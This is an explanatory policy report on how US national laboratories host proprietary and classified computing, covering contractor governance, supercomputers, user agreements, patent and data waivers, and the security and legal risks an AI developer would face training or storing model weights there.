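# Proprietary and Classified Computing for Industry at the US National Laboratories, and What It Implies for Training Frontier AI There

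## The laboratories, their computers and the question about AI

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for 17 national laboratories. The system grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, and its work now ranges from particle physics and batteries to nuclear warheads. Several of the laboratories run supercomputers that rank among the fastest in the world. Companies can win or buy time on some of these machines and keep their results confidential. Other machines are on isolated networks, and people with security clearances use them mainly for nuclear weapons work. Some writers on AI policy now want frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day, to be trained at laboratory sites because they think foreign spies would find the models harder to steal there.

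### Who owns a laboratory and who runs it

A typical national laboratory is government property with a privately employed staff. The pattern dates from the Manhattan Project, when federal officials brought in the University of California to run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the site, the buildings and the equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, 16 of the 17 laboratories now work this way. (The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has federal staff.)

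Congress kept the model in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and spending, while the laboratory contractor handles day-to-day operations, according to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy* puts the contractor's average fee below 3.5% of a laboratory's annual operating costs, and below 1% at the laboratories that do mostly open science. DOE can replace a contractor without dismantling the laboratory, since the buildings and machines stay where they are.

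The contractors range from universities to industrial companies. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle, runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, outside Chicago, and the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley. The contractor at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, is Triad National Security, which NNSA (2026) lists as a joint body of Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University. Industrial companies have run Sandia for most of its history, beginning with a subsidiary of Western Electric, followed later by Lockheed Martin and, since 2017, a subsidiary of Honeywell.

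An outside company therefore signs its agreement with the contractor, though DOE decides what kinds of agreement the contractor may offer. The people who would protect the company's secrets are mostly private-sector employees applying government rules, even at the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

### Open science and weapons

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley. Much of their purpose is to share expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers. DOE calls these user facilities, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* describes them as giving researchers access to such equipment. Scientists from universities, companies and other countries apply for time, and most publish what they find.

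Three other laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside DOE. Its main jobs are maintaining the nuclear stockpile, preventing proliferation, responding to nuclear emergencies and supplying the Navy with reactors and fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The three laboratories, four production plants and the former test site in Nevada make up a weapons complex of eight sites. The remaining four national laboratories answer to other DOE offices and matter little here.

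The division is not strict, since Livermore and Los Alamos do a good deal of unclassified research and Oak Ridge has cleared staff who do secret work. The security of a particular computer therefore depends on the network it is on and who may log in, rather than on which laboratory it belongs to.

### The computers

An open supercomputer here means a laboratory machine for unclassified work that approved outside users can reach over the internet. Not every result from these machines becomes public. DOE's main open computing centers are at Oak Ridge, which operates the Frontier supercomputer; Argonne, which operates Aurora; and Berkeley, home of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC). The largest classified machine is El Capitan, at Livermore.

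TOP500, a project that ranks supercomputers twice a year, measures their speed in exaflop/s. One exaflop/s is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. The figures below come from TOP500's June *Highlights* (2026). They still stood in November, when the ten leading systems had not changed (TOP500, 2026).

| Machine | Laboratory | Main use | Standard speed (exaflop/s) | Mixed-precision speed (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) |
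|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified | 1.81 | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Open | 1.35 | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Open | 1.01 | 11.6 | 38.7 |

These are the second, third and fourth fastest machines on the list, behind LineShine in Shenzhen, China. The two speed columns differ because the standard test requires 64-bit numbers, which physical simulations often need. AI models can be trained with much less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. The mixed-precision column is therefore the better guide for AI, but it also comes from a benchmark (solving a large system of equations), and a real training run would be slower.

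NERSC's main machine, Perlmutter, is much smaller, at about 0.08 exaflop/s on the standard test, but it serves thousands of scientists. Oak Ridge also has a new machine, Lux, which the chipmaker AMD developed with DOE. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, Lux debuted at number 14 on the list in November and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal.

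For classified work, Los Alamos has Crossroads, which runs weapons simulations, and Venado, which has Nvidia chips suited to AI and which the laboratory moved from open to classified work in 2025. Los Alamos also plans to use two more machines, Mission for classified work and Vision for open science, which should be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, according to NNSA (2026).

A high place on this list is a poor guide to who has the most computing power for AI, because AI companies seldom enter their own clusters. Microsoft's Eagle, at number 7, is a rare exception. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) linked the shortage to AI data centers, which are absorbing the new hardware. The biggest private AI sites now draw hundreds of megawatts, and a few approach a gigawatt, more than 30 times what El Capitan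 uses.

### Proprietary and classified

The laboratories protect two very different kinds of work that people call "secret". In proprietary work, a company keeps the data and results confidential for commercial reasons. Classified work involves information whose disclosure the government restricts by law, and is open only to people with a clearance and a need to know the particular information.

An engine manufacturer might want to use Frontier to simulate the airflow around a new turbine blade whose design is a trade secret. If it signs an agreement for proprietary use, it pays the full cost and, with limited exceptions, keeps the technical data and the rights to any invention, as the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* explains. It can then keep the design secret, show it to a partner, patent it or publish it. Under the ordinary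 agreement for basic research, the data would become public.

Los Alamos is responsible for the "safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package" in nuclear weapons, according to NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so physicists there simulate how an aging warhead would perform. Neither the physicists nor the contractor that pays them can decide to publish the results, because the secrets belong to the government. Passing them to someone without a clearance is a crime.

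For AI, the most important difference between the two kinds of protection is whom they are meant to keep out. The engine manufacturer worries about other engine manufacturers, some of which may have accounts on the same computer. It needs the laboratory to keep users' files separate, make sure laboratory staff are discreet and leave the design out of public reports. Nobody designed these measures to stop a foreign intelligence service that can spend years trying to get in. The physicist's employers worry about such a service and about any uncleared person who might help it, including colleagues who work nearby. But a clearance does nothing in itself to stop commercial leakage, because an engineer who has one can still leave a company for its rival and use what they know there.

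Controlled unclassified information, which the government must protect but has not classified, falls between the two. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* mentions computing systems for all three levels: open science, controlled unclassified and classified.

Foreign states also take an interest in the laboratories' open side. In a paper for a February 2025 hearing, the House Science Committee (2025) noted that Congress had directed DOE to restrict laboratory access for people from "countries of risk", and warned that hostile actors had since changed their tactics. The warning expresses a legislature's concern and does not measure actual losses, but it bears on how much safety an open laboratory can offer an AI developer.

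### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training produces these weights. A computer repeatedly runs the model on an enormous amount of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Inference is the use of the finished model. When a person types a question, for example, the computer applies the weights, which no longer change, to produce an answer.

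A rough calculation shows how unequal the two are. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and the cost of inference at two operations per weight for every token the model produces. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, all of them in use at every step, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

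- Training takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. El Capitan, running at its mixed-precision benchmark speed and doing nothing else, would need about 83 days. In practice it would probably need several times that.
- Producing one token takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. The developer could generate 60 trillion tokens for the price of the training run.
- The weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes.

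The model is invented and the rule is crude, since many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. But the asymmetry is real, and it is the reason that theft is attractive. Training ties up a very large cluster for months. The product fits on a portable drive, and a single rack of modern AI chips can run it. Whoever copies the weights gets the result of the developer's spending without the spending. (Serving millions of customers still takes a great many racks, but a thief may have no customers.)

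For a developer, that means a competitor could end up with its most valuable asset. Governments worry more about what a hostile state or criminal group could do with the model, such as breaking into computer networks. A company that offers its model only as an online service can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and the thief can train the model further so that it stops refusing. The developer can't recall the copy and, because the original is still in place, may not notice the theft.

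Model weights don't fit well into either of the laboratories' two categories, proprietary and classified. Legally, they are usually a company's trade secret, like a turbine blade design, but the most capable thief is a foreign state, as with a warhead design. A weapons simulation can stay inside one building indefinitely, while a commercial model needs a copy of its weights everywhere the company runs it to serve customers. Even perfect security during training at a laboratory would not protect those copies.

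### The question, and three things it could mean

The US national laboratories have guarded nuclear secrets against foreign states for eighty years, and they let companies do confidential work on some of the world's largest computers. Advocates argue that, with this experience, the laboratories could host the training of frontier AI models.

Ties between the laboratories and the AI industry are already close. The Genesis Mission, a government program begun by President Trump's executive order in November 2025, joins DOE's laboratories with companies and universities to apply AI to science, energy and national security. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counted more than 340 members in the mission's consortium by July 2026, 157 of them private companies. Lux is the program's first supercomputer. However, joint scientific work is very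 different from a company training its own flagship model at a secure laboratory site.

The argument's weak point is that its two halves mostly describe different computers. Companies do their confidential work on machines like Frontier, which thousands of people use over the internet, while the laboratories keep nuclear secrets on machines like El Capitan, which outside companies ordinarily can't use for their own business. Experience with one kind of machine doesn't automatically carry over to the other. "Training at a national laboratory" could also mean any of three arrangements.

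A company could train on a laboratory's **open machine**. The government would own the computer, the contractor would operate it, and the company would use it under a proprietary agreement, alongside many other users. This arrangement has the most precedent in industry. It offers protection from competitors but considerably less from states.

The company could instead work inside a laboratory's **classified environment**, on an isolated network with cleared staff. This environment is designed to protect against the right adversary. However, most of the company's researchers could not enter until they were cleared, and moving data, code and finished weights across the boundary would be deliberately slow. In the closest precedent, OpenAI placed a finished model's weights on Venado for inference, which involved no frontier training.

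The company could instead build a private data center on **leased DOE land**. It would own the building and the chips, employ the operators and run its own network. Size would be much less of an obstacle, because the company could build as much as its money and electricity supply allowed. But the lease would not by itself provide the laboratory's security. The computers would be only as secure as the company made them or the lease required, and any guards, cleared staff or counterintelligence help from the neighboring laboratory would need a separate contract.

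## User agreements for proprietary work on open supercomputers

To use a laboratory's open machine, a company signs a user agreement, a standard contract that lets an outside organization use a laboratory facility. The two main versions differ in what the user gives in return, as *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) describes for Argonne. A non-proprietary user gets free computer time in exchange for publications, while a proprietary user pays full cost recovery, a price that covers the government's whole cost of the use.

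### From proposal to deletion

The engine manufacturer with a secret turbine blade must first describe its project without revealing the secret. Three programs allocate time on Frontier and Aurora, and each requires a proposal. The largest, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), awards up to 60% of the hours. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which DOE's Office of Science manages, awards up to 30%. The directors of the Oak Ridge and Argonne computing centers award the remaining 10%.

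INCITE is slow. It takes proposals from April to June, announces awards in the autumn and lets the winners onto the machines in January. Only a quarter to a third of new proposals have historically succeeded, according to INCITE (2024), and a proprietary proposal goes through the same peer review as any other. The program bars confidential information from its proposal website. If the company thinks reviewers can't judge the project without it, the project leader must contact the program's manager at least a month before the deadline and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The reviewers then see the material. They come from universities, laboratories and companies, many of them outside the United States, and because the review is anonymous the company can't make its own agreement with each one. (They all sign a standard one.)

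A company in a hurry can apply for the director's allocation. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates Frontier, accepts applications year-round and grants up to 20,000 node-hours. A node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-hour is one node running for an hour.

That is enough for a serious engineering study but very little for AI. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists 20 million node-hours on Frontier for all ALCC projects combined and limits each project's request to 2 million. If those 20 million are 30% of Frontier's annual node-hours, a director's allocation equals less than three hours of the whole machine, and the largest ALCC request equals about 11 days. The hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier would need all of Frontier for about 120 days, even at the machine's benchmark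 speed. INCITE also expects most of its Frontier awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, though it can award more.

OLCF's *Lens User Guide*, from about 2013, describes the steps a project at Oak Ridge goes through after it receives its hours. The laboratory's export-control staff read the project description and decide whether the work will involve sensitive or proprietary data. If it will, the security team arranges a call with the project leader to discuss protection. The leader also has to go through the laboratory's personnel system, which could take 15 days or more, and the company and the contractor have to sign the user agreement. ORNL's *Become a User* describes this agreement as a master document for all of the laboratory's facilities, with an appendix for each project.

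OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) keeps the export-control review and assigns much of the later administrative work to the company's project leader. The leader approves colleagues' account applications, tells the center when someone leaves or the scope of the work changes, and submits quarterly progress reports. The form bars applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria but does not name China or Russia.

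In October 2026, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) announced on its *Support Center* site that users on research projects would soon need a master agreement between their institution and the laboratory. Each team member must also sign an acknowledgment of the terms before running anything, according to ALCF's *What you need to do*.

Under Berkeley Lab's *Designated User Facility Agreements* (2021), non-proprietary users get access once the agreement is signed, but proprietary users must wait until the laboratory has received their funds. The company's engineers then get individual accounts and log in over the internet with a one-time passcode. The account terms ALCF (2026) issued in May forbid group accounts and sharing passcode tokens.

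A company that pays still shares the machine with other users. OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) warns that confidential and ordinary projects may run at the same time, and that foreign nationals may be on the system while the company's code is running. The center relies on access controls to keep each user to their own part of the machine. A company that wants more separation can request a reservation, but the center charges for all of the reserved capacity, used or not. OLCF's policy guide, parts of which date from an earlier machine called Titan, says the center will cancel a reservation if activity stays below half of the reserved capacity for more than 30 minutes.

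When the work ends, the company has 30 days to remove its sensitive data from Oak Ridge's systems. It must use an approved program that overwrites the files with patterns and random data, since ordinary deletion can leave the contents recoverable. Overwriting doesn't work on the center's long-term archive, which spreads data over disks, tapes and servers. The center considers secure deletion from the archive impossible and asks users not to store sensitive data there long term. As a fallback, it locks the archive's hardware in cabinets and demagnetizes any tape or disk it removes.

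### What the government charges and who owns the results

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a 1974 law on energy research, the government owns inventions made under an arrangement with DOE unless DOE waives the government's rights. The laws define "arrangement" so broadly that even renting a machine counts. DOE uses class waivers to give up these rights for whole groups of users at once. Two general waivers and three exceptions set the terms on the open supercomputers.

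| DOE decision | Computer time | Company's inventions | Data and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary waiver (2008) | Full cost | Company owns them, with no government license | Company keeps them and supplies a non-confidential report |
| Non-proprietary waiver (2008) | Free | Company owns them, with a government license and march-in rights | Government may use and publish them |
| INCITE exception (2007) | Below full cost allowed | Company owns them, with no government license | Company releases an agreed list and keeps the rest |
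| Oak Ridge director's allocation (2009 pilot, widened 2011) | Below full cost allowed | As for INCITE | As for INCITE |
| ALCC exception (2014) | Below full cost allowed | As for INCITE, mainly for US firms | As for INCITE |

(March-in rights let the government force the owner of an invention to license it to others, for example when the owner is not developing it.)

The proprietary waiver, the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*, explains why DOE asked for so little. The user pays for everything, including any federal administrative charge, which reduces what the government spends on the facility. The user doesn't collaborate with laboratory scientists, so it takes none of their ideas. DOE also observed that proprietary users seldom invent anything at the facility, because they mostly go there to examine a material or confirm research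 they have already done elsewhere.

That last reason makes sense for a company that brings a sample to an X-ray source, and the standard agreement attached to the waiver has a minimum charge of one eight-hour shift. The reason fits AI training badly, since the developer would be making its most valuable product on the government's machine. A note in the same agreement lets a laboratory refuse confidential treatment for data first produced at the facility, unless the data embody secrets that the user already had. This could matter for AI training because new weights are data first produced at the facility. A developer could argue that they embody its secret methods and training data, but it would do better to make sure that the laboratory hasn't taken up the option to refuse.

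For free use, the Department of Energy issued a separate 2008 waiver under the same title. It covers users who want to learn what a facility can do or to advance general knowledge, and who intend to publish. The government gets a free license to every invention and unlimited rights in data that the work produces or that is "specifically used" in it. INCITE tells applicants that confidential software or input data do not by themselves make a project proprietary. A company could therefore bring a secret design to a free project in good faith and find that the contract gives the government rights in it, so it would need to check the wording first.

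The Department of Energy (DOE) made the exceptions because full cost kept companies away. Its 2014 *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users* describes the exceptions that preceded it. In 2007 DOE let industrial users under INCITE do proprietary work without paying full cost if they released "a meaningful list of research results and data". In 2009 it let Oak Ridge try the same with the director's allocation for a year and at most three projects, and in 2011 it removed both limits. The 2014 waiver extended the terms to ALCC projects at Oak Ridge, Argonne and NERSC, with small and medium-sized businesses particularly in mind. To qualify, a project must have no federal funding. A foreign-controlled company also needs a finding by a senior DOE official that its participation serves the interests of the United States.

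On paper, then, a company can keep nearly everything and pay less than full cost, but the programs' own guidance is less generous. In 2008, INCITE told companies that a proprietary agreement would include full cost recovery, only a year after the exception that made this unnecessary. Its 2024 policy and its current guidance for 2027 awards do the same, even though Berkeley Lab's 2021 policy still lists the INCITE waiver among its governing documents. Both are probably right, because a waiver permits DOE to offer better terms but does not oblige INCITE to pass them on. OLCF is more flexible because it charges only if the output is "strictly proprietary", which would allow a company to release some results and withhold others. But an AI developer would presumably want to withhold the weights, the code and the details of the training run, and might have trouble agreeing on a "meaningful" list.

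The price is hard to find out in advance. NERSC sets its rates every fiscal year and leaves the figure blank in its standard form, while OLCF's page for companies mentions a cost recovery fee without an amount. AIwire's *Giving Businesses Access to the World's No. 2 Supercomputer* (2016) reported a fee for Titan of $0.03196 per core-hour, a core being one of the processing units in a computer chip. Companies used 263 million hours on Titan in 2014, which would have cost them about $8.4 million at that rate. This was 6% of the machine's time, so all of Titan for a year would have cost roughly $140 million. The rate can't be applied to Frontier, which has very different chips. The companies didn't pay it either, because none had chosen the paid confidential option in the first seven years of Oak Ridge's industrial program.

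### The NERSC agreement, clause by clause

NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) sets the terms for paying companies. It follows DOE's standard text of 2008, with additions for a computing center. Asterisks mark the articles that the laboratory can't change without approval from a DOE contracting officer, and a warning in capital letters at the top says that requesting changes will delay access. The marked articles include those on scheduling, liability, inventions, data, security and termination, so a company can negotiate little of importance with the laboratory alone. For companies that need more flexibility, the form suggests a cooperative research agreement or paid work by the laboratory.

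Article I covers what becomes public. The company must describe the work in non-confidential terms, and the title and scope may be released. The company and the contractor must also agree on a meaningful list of results and data to publish. DOE's standard proprietary agreement has no such list. DOE devised it as the condition for companies that don't pay full cost, but NERSC requires it even of companies that do. Under Article IX, the company must also submit a non-confidential report at the end.

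Under Article III, the company pays in advance, and the laboratory may stop the work if the advance runs low. The rates can change during the year. Article VI gives the contractor sole discretion over scheduling. The company is therefore buying time on a shared machine with no promised completion date, which is harder for a firm racing its competitors to accept than for an academic group.

The patent terms in Article VIII are generous. The company must report each invention within six months of making it and can then claim full ownership. The government gets a license only to inventions that the company has built into the facility itself.

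Article IX, on data, defines a company's "proprietary data" as technical data that embody trade secrets, that the company developed at private expense and that it has marked as proprietary. The government and the contractor may not disclose properly marked data to anyone else, but they may challenge the marking. The company alone is responsible for marking its data.

The company must also remove everything by the time the agreement ends. The government gains "unlimited rights" in any technical data left behind, including marked trade secrets, so it may use, copy or disclose them for any purpose and allow others to do so. Backup copies are an exception, and NERSC may keep them until it deletes or overwrites them. However, the exception refers to backups "as described in Article V", which is about physical property and doesn't mention backups. The intention is clear enough from the rest of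 the contract, but a company with valuable secrets would want the mistake corrected before signing.

The security terms are in Article XII. In DOE's standard text, this article is a single paragraph on export controls, but NERSC's version makes the company solely responsible for protecting the information it stores, processes or sends through the laboratory's systems. The company must examine NERSC's protections, such as passwords and file permissions, and store only what it considers safe under them. It can ask NERSC not to back up particular files. It needs written permission to bring in personal information or export-controlled data, and the laboratory may refuse without giving reasons. The article bans classified information and the design or development of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

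Two of these restrictions would cause problems for an AI developer but not for an engine manufacturer. Language models are usually trained on text from the web, which contains many people's names and personal details. Developers also routinely test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and those tests are close enough to the banned subjects that developers would want an explicit ruling first.

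The same article gives DOE and the contractor an unrestricted right to inspect all of the company's code, files and data. The stated purpose is to check compliance with the article and the law. The article does not require them to warn the company, have a reason for suspicion or keep a record that the company can see afterwards.

Article VII covers liability. The government and the contractor give no warranty about the condition of the facility, and neither side is liable to the other for consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a failure, such as lost business. The company also promises to cover claims against the laboratory in several situations, such as when the company uses the work in a product that injures somebody. In the 2008 waiver, DOE explained that it made the general indemnity broader for proprietary users than for others because proprietary work does not advance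 DOE's research mission.

The last articles cover disputes, conflicts with other documents, and termination. A dispute goes first to the laboratory's ombudsman, then possibly to a mediator and a neutral evaluator whose decision is not binding, and finally to court. Article XV gives the agreement precedence over any other document that either side issues for the work, so a company could not rely on more reassuring language in a proposal or side letter if it conflicted with the agreement. Under Article XVI, either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and NERSC can end it immediately if it decides that a user has broken its policies. Obligations that by their nature outlast the agreement stay in force. These should include the duty not to disclose marked data.

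### An AI developer's weights under these terms

Suppose an AI developer signs this agreement, pays the full cost and copies its two-terabyte file of weights to NERSC's Perlmutter to train the model further. The weights are recorded information of a technical nature and embody trade secrets, so they should qualify as proprietary data once the developer has marked them. The marking rules call for a legend on the cover page and a note of each page it applies to, but a weight file has no pages. The developer could put the legend in the file's name and in an accompanying document, and ask the laboratory to confirm in writing that this is sufficient.

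The protection against a competitor is then reasonable. A rival with its own account on Perlmutter can't open the file unless the permissions are wrong or it breaks in. Asking the laboratory wouldn't work either, because the contractor would breach its contract by handing the file over. The rival would still see the project's title and scope, the results on the agreed list, and the final report.

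At Oak Ridge, OLCF's policy guide states that employees and authorized vendor staff with administrator privileges can reach all data on its systems and log in as any user. They generally will not discuss a user's data or give others access to it. The center's 2024 form for industrial projects also lets approved subcontractors see confidential information when they help with a project, unless the company's project leader objects to them by name. All of these people must protect what they see. The developer therefore relies on the discretion of people it hasn't chosen, some of whom work for other companies.

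The agreement gives the developer hardly any protection against the government. DOE or the contractor could inspect the weights at NERSC under Article XII, and the ban on disclosure wouldn't stop them from passing the weights to another federal agency, because that agency is also part of the government. The agreement doesn't give the government a general license to use marked weights for its own purposes, but the developer might never find out that anyone had inspected them.

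Oak Ridge's terms are more explicit. The login notice in its rules for sensitive data states that officials may copy and inspect any file and disclose it to authorized officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign". The center's policy guide lets it do so without notice, and for up to three years after the user's access ends. An older form, OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2011), required project leaders to hand over relevant files in an audit. The 2024 version omits this requirement, but the login notice makes it largely unnecessary. These conditions are normal on federal computers and give most companies little reason for concern, but they might matter a good deal to a developer whose model interests the military or the intelligence agencies.

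A user agreement protects against a foreign intelligence service only through the security it funds. INCITE tells applicants that the Oak Ridge and Argonne centers protect data at the "moderate" level of the federal government's catalogue of security controls. Federal standards assign that level to systems where a breach would do serious harm, and a higher level to those where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. INCITE adds that the centers can't guarantee zero risk, and that a project can discuss stronger protection with them at its own expense. An AI developer would need to do so, and the standard terms don't specify what protection it could buy. Encrypting the stored weights would help against a thief who got only the disks, but much less against one who controlled the running machine, which ordinarily has to hold the weights in readable form to train them.

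If an intruder copied the weights, the developer would very likely bear the loss itself. It has no warranty and has accepted sole responsibility for the security of its data. Nothing in the agreement obliges NERSC to tell the developer about the breach, although other rules might. The developer's best argument is probably in Article V, which makes the contractor responsible for loss or damage to a user's property through gross negligence or willful misconduct. But that article is mainly about equipment and materials, and a court might not accept that a copied file is lost or damaged property when the original is still there. Even if the court did, most of the harm would be future income lost to whoever now had the model, which looks very much like the consequential damage that Article VII excludes.

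The developer could even face claims over harm to others. If a thief used the stolen model to damage someone's property and the victim sued the laboratory, the laboratory could try to pass the cost to the developer under the general indemnity, which covers harm from information that the user supplied. The developer would answer that the harm resulted directly from the laboratory's poor security, which the indemnity excludes. Nobody seems to have had this dispute over model weights, and it isn't clear who would win.

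Commercial cloud companies also limit their liability and leave much of the security to the customer, so these terms are less harsh than they look in isolation. The rule on leftover data is a more unusual risk. Under Article V, a company has 60 days after the agreement ends to collect its equipment, but Article IX allows no time to collect its data. With 30 days' notice, the developer could copy out its weights and then erase them, along with the intermediate versions saved during training. If NERSC ended the agreement immediately over a policy violation and closed the accounts, the developer might have no way to remove anything, and under Article IX the government would acquire the right to publish the model.

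## What companies have run on the open supercomputers

No company appears to have put anything like a frontier model's weights on the open supercomputers under these terms. Companies have mostly used the machines to simulate physical products, especially engines and turbines, and many have published results in exchange for free computing time.

### Company projects and their share of the hours

Oak Ridge has the most detailed public figures, because its computing center counts company projects in a yearly assessment for DOE. *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2021* (Abraham, Abston et al., 2022) lists 37 company projects for 2021, and *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston et al., 2025) lists 38 for 2024. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's assessment for 2022 and its *OLCF 2023 OAR Report* give the figures for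 the years between.

| Year | Company projects | New that year | Summit, million node-hours (share) | Frontier, million node-hours (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 3.9 (11%) | – |
| 2022 | 37 | 22 | 5.5 (16%) | – |
| 2023 | 39 | 22 | 4.6 (15%) | 16.8 (36%) |
| 2024 | 38 | 27 | 3.8 (18%) | 8.4 (13%) |

Summit was Oak Ridge's main machine before Frontier and ran until late 2024. Frontier entered full production in April 2023, so its first figure covers about nine months.

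The number of projects barely changed in four years, but the companies' share of the hours varied widely. Across both machines, it fell from about 28% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, compared with 6% on Titan in 2014. A few large awards account for most of the variation. In 2024, director's allocations made up a third of the new company projects but only 4% of the hours awarded to companies, while INCITE made up 54% of those hours.

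*Two Decades of Leadership* (Shankar, 2025) reports 175 industrial projects in five years, but this total probably includes long projects more than once. The yearly assessments imply about 108 separate projects from 2021 to 2024, of which 19 were already running and 89 were new. For all 175 to be separate projects, the fifth year would have to add another 67, far more than started in any of those four years.

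These totals are small compared with what training a large AI model would take. The companies together used 8.4 million node-hours on Frontier in 2024, equal to about 37 days of the whole machine. Training the hypothetical trillion-weight model would take the whole machine about 120 days even at benchmark speed, more than three times as long.

"Industrial" is also a broad label. The 2023 assessment includes General Atomics, a company that studies fusion. In 2021, Abraham and colleagues listed DOE as a funder of the company's fusion simulations, which are closer to academic physics than to product development.

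Comparable figures for Argonne and NERSC are hard to find. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reported more than 2,000 users in 2024, but that total includes university and government scientists. *Update on Argonne Leadership Computing Facility* (Martin 2024) lists proprietary projects as a separate category but does not give their number. The Oak Ridge series stops at 2024. As of July 2026, the 2024 assessment was the latest one listed in the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Center Reports*.

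### How much of the work was confidential

Only some company projects are confidential. OLCF charges no fee to companies that release meaningful results and do their best to publish them. A 2020 version of its page for companies indicates that most projects at the center use this option.

The US Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations* for the 2014 class waiver gives the most specific number. Oak Ridge projects under the earlier waiver for director's allocations rose from two in the first year to nine in fiscal 2014. These projects had the right to keep most of their data secret, but the count doesn't show how much any of them withheld.

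A count from Oak Ridge's own security reviews wouldn't settle the matter either. According to the 2024 assessment by Abraham and colleagues, an export-control officer puts every project in one of three categories. Category 1 is open research with nothing proprietary in it. Categories 2 and 3 cover proprietary data, but also sensitive subjects and export-controlled technology. Category 3 adds medical and personal records, so a university hospital's project could be in the same category as an engine manufacturer's.

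Most of the companies' hours came through INCITE, and that work seems to have been mostly open. Companies won 23 new INCITE awards at Oak Ridge between 2021 and 2024. Fourteen of those projects had a university or laboratory as a partner, and academic partners generally need to publish.

Frontier also has an "enhanced" enclave, a more protected part of the system. The earlier enclave on Summit was for medical records and data subject to arms-export rules. In 2024, only one project with a director's allocation used the enhanced enclave, and it belonged to Georgia Tech. The companies with director's allocations worked in the ordinary enclave.

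Even for confidential projects, some details are public. The 2024 assessment lists the leader, institution, title and hours of each project with a director's allocation. It shows, for example, that Pratt & Whitney used 40,629 node-hours to check its models of aircraft combustors. Rivals can see what Pratt & Whitney is working on, but not what it found. An AI developer might mind this more, because competitors could use the hours to estimate the size of its training run.

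### Jet engines, gas turbines and nuclear documents

GE has used the laboratories' machines for many years, for projects ranging from open research to the design of a future product. In 2021, Abraham and colleagues described a project that GE Aviation ran with the University of Melbourne under INCITE. A jet engine's high-pressure turbine is hard to study in physical tests, and engineers usually simulate it with simplified turbulence models that are not entirely accurate. The team used Summit to compute the turbulence directly, down to eddies within tens of microns of the blade surface. It ran five cases under realistic engine conditions, and in the one with the fastest flow, strong shock waves caused extra energy loss.

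Burning 1% less fuel across a fleet of engines saves about $1 billion a year. Yet two of the researchers, Zhao and Sandberg, published the findings in the *Journal of Turbomachinery*, where any engine manufacturer could read them. Any changes GE then made to its blades would have stayed inside the company.

GE's work on Frontier was closer to a product. GE and the French manufacturer Safran are developing an engine with an open fan, which has no casing around its blades, and they aim to cut fuel consumption by more than 20%. To judge the design, GE's engineers had to know how air flows around the blades and how much noise it makes, but earlier computers had limited them to simulations at a reduced scale. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, they used Frontier to simulate the flow at the scale and conditions of real flight for the first time. Even so, ITPro's *Is the Top500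 meaningless?* reports that Frontier can simulate an engine with at most 14 blades.

GE was the leading industrial user of Frontier in 2023, through an ALCC award, but the assessment doesn't separate GE's hours from those of other companies. It includes a picture of the turbulence near a blade tip and a general account of the benefits, but no measurements of efficiency or noise. A technical publication was still in preparation.

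Public figures show that GE Vernova, which GE formed from its power businesses and spun off in 2024, used 54,612 node-hours on Frontier, more than twice its latest allocation of 20,000. The company wanted to predict how manufacturing methods affect the small holes that let cooling air out over the hot parts of a gas turbine. The 2024 assessment describes the problem but doesn't give the results.

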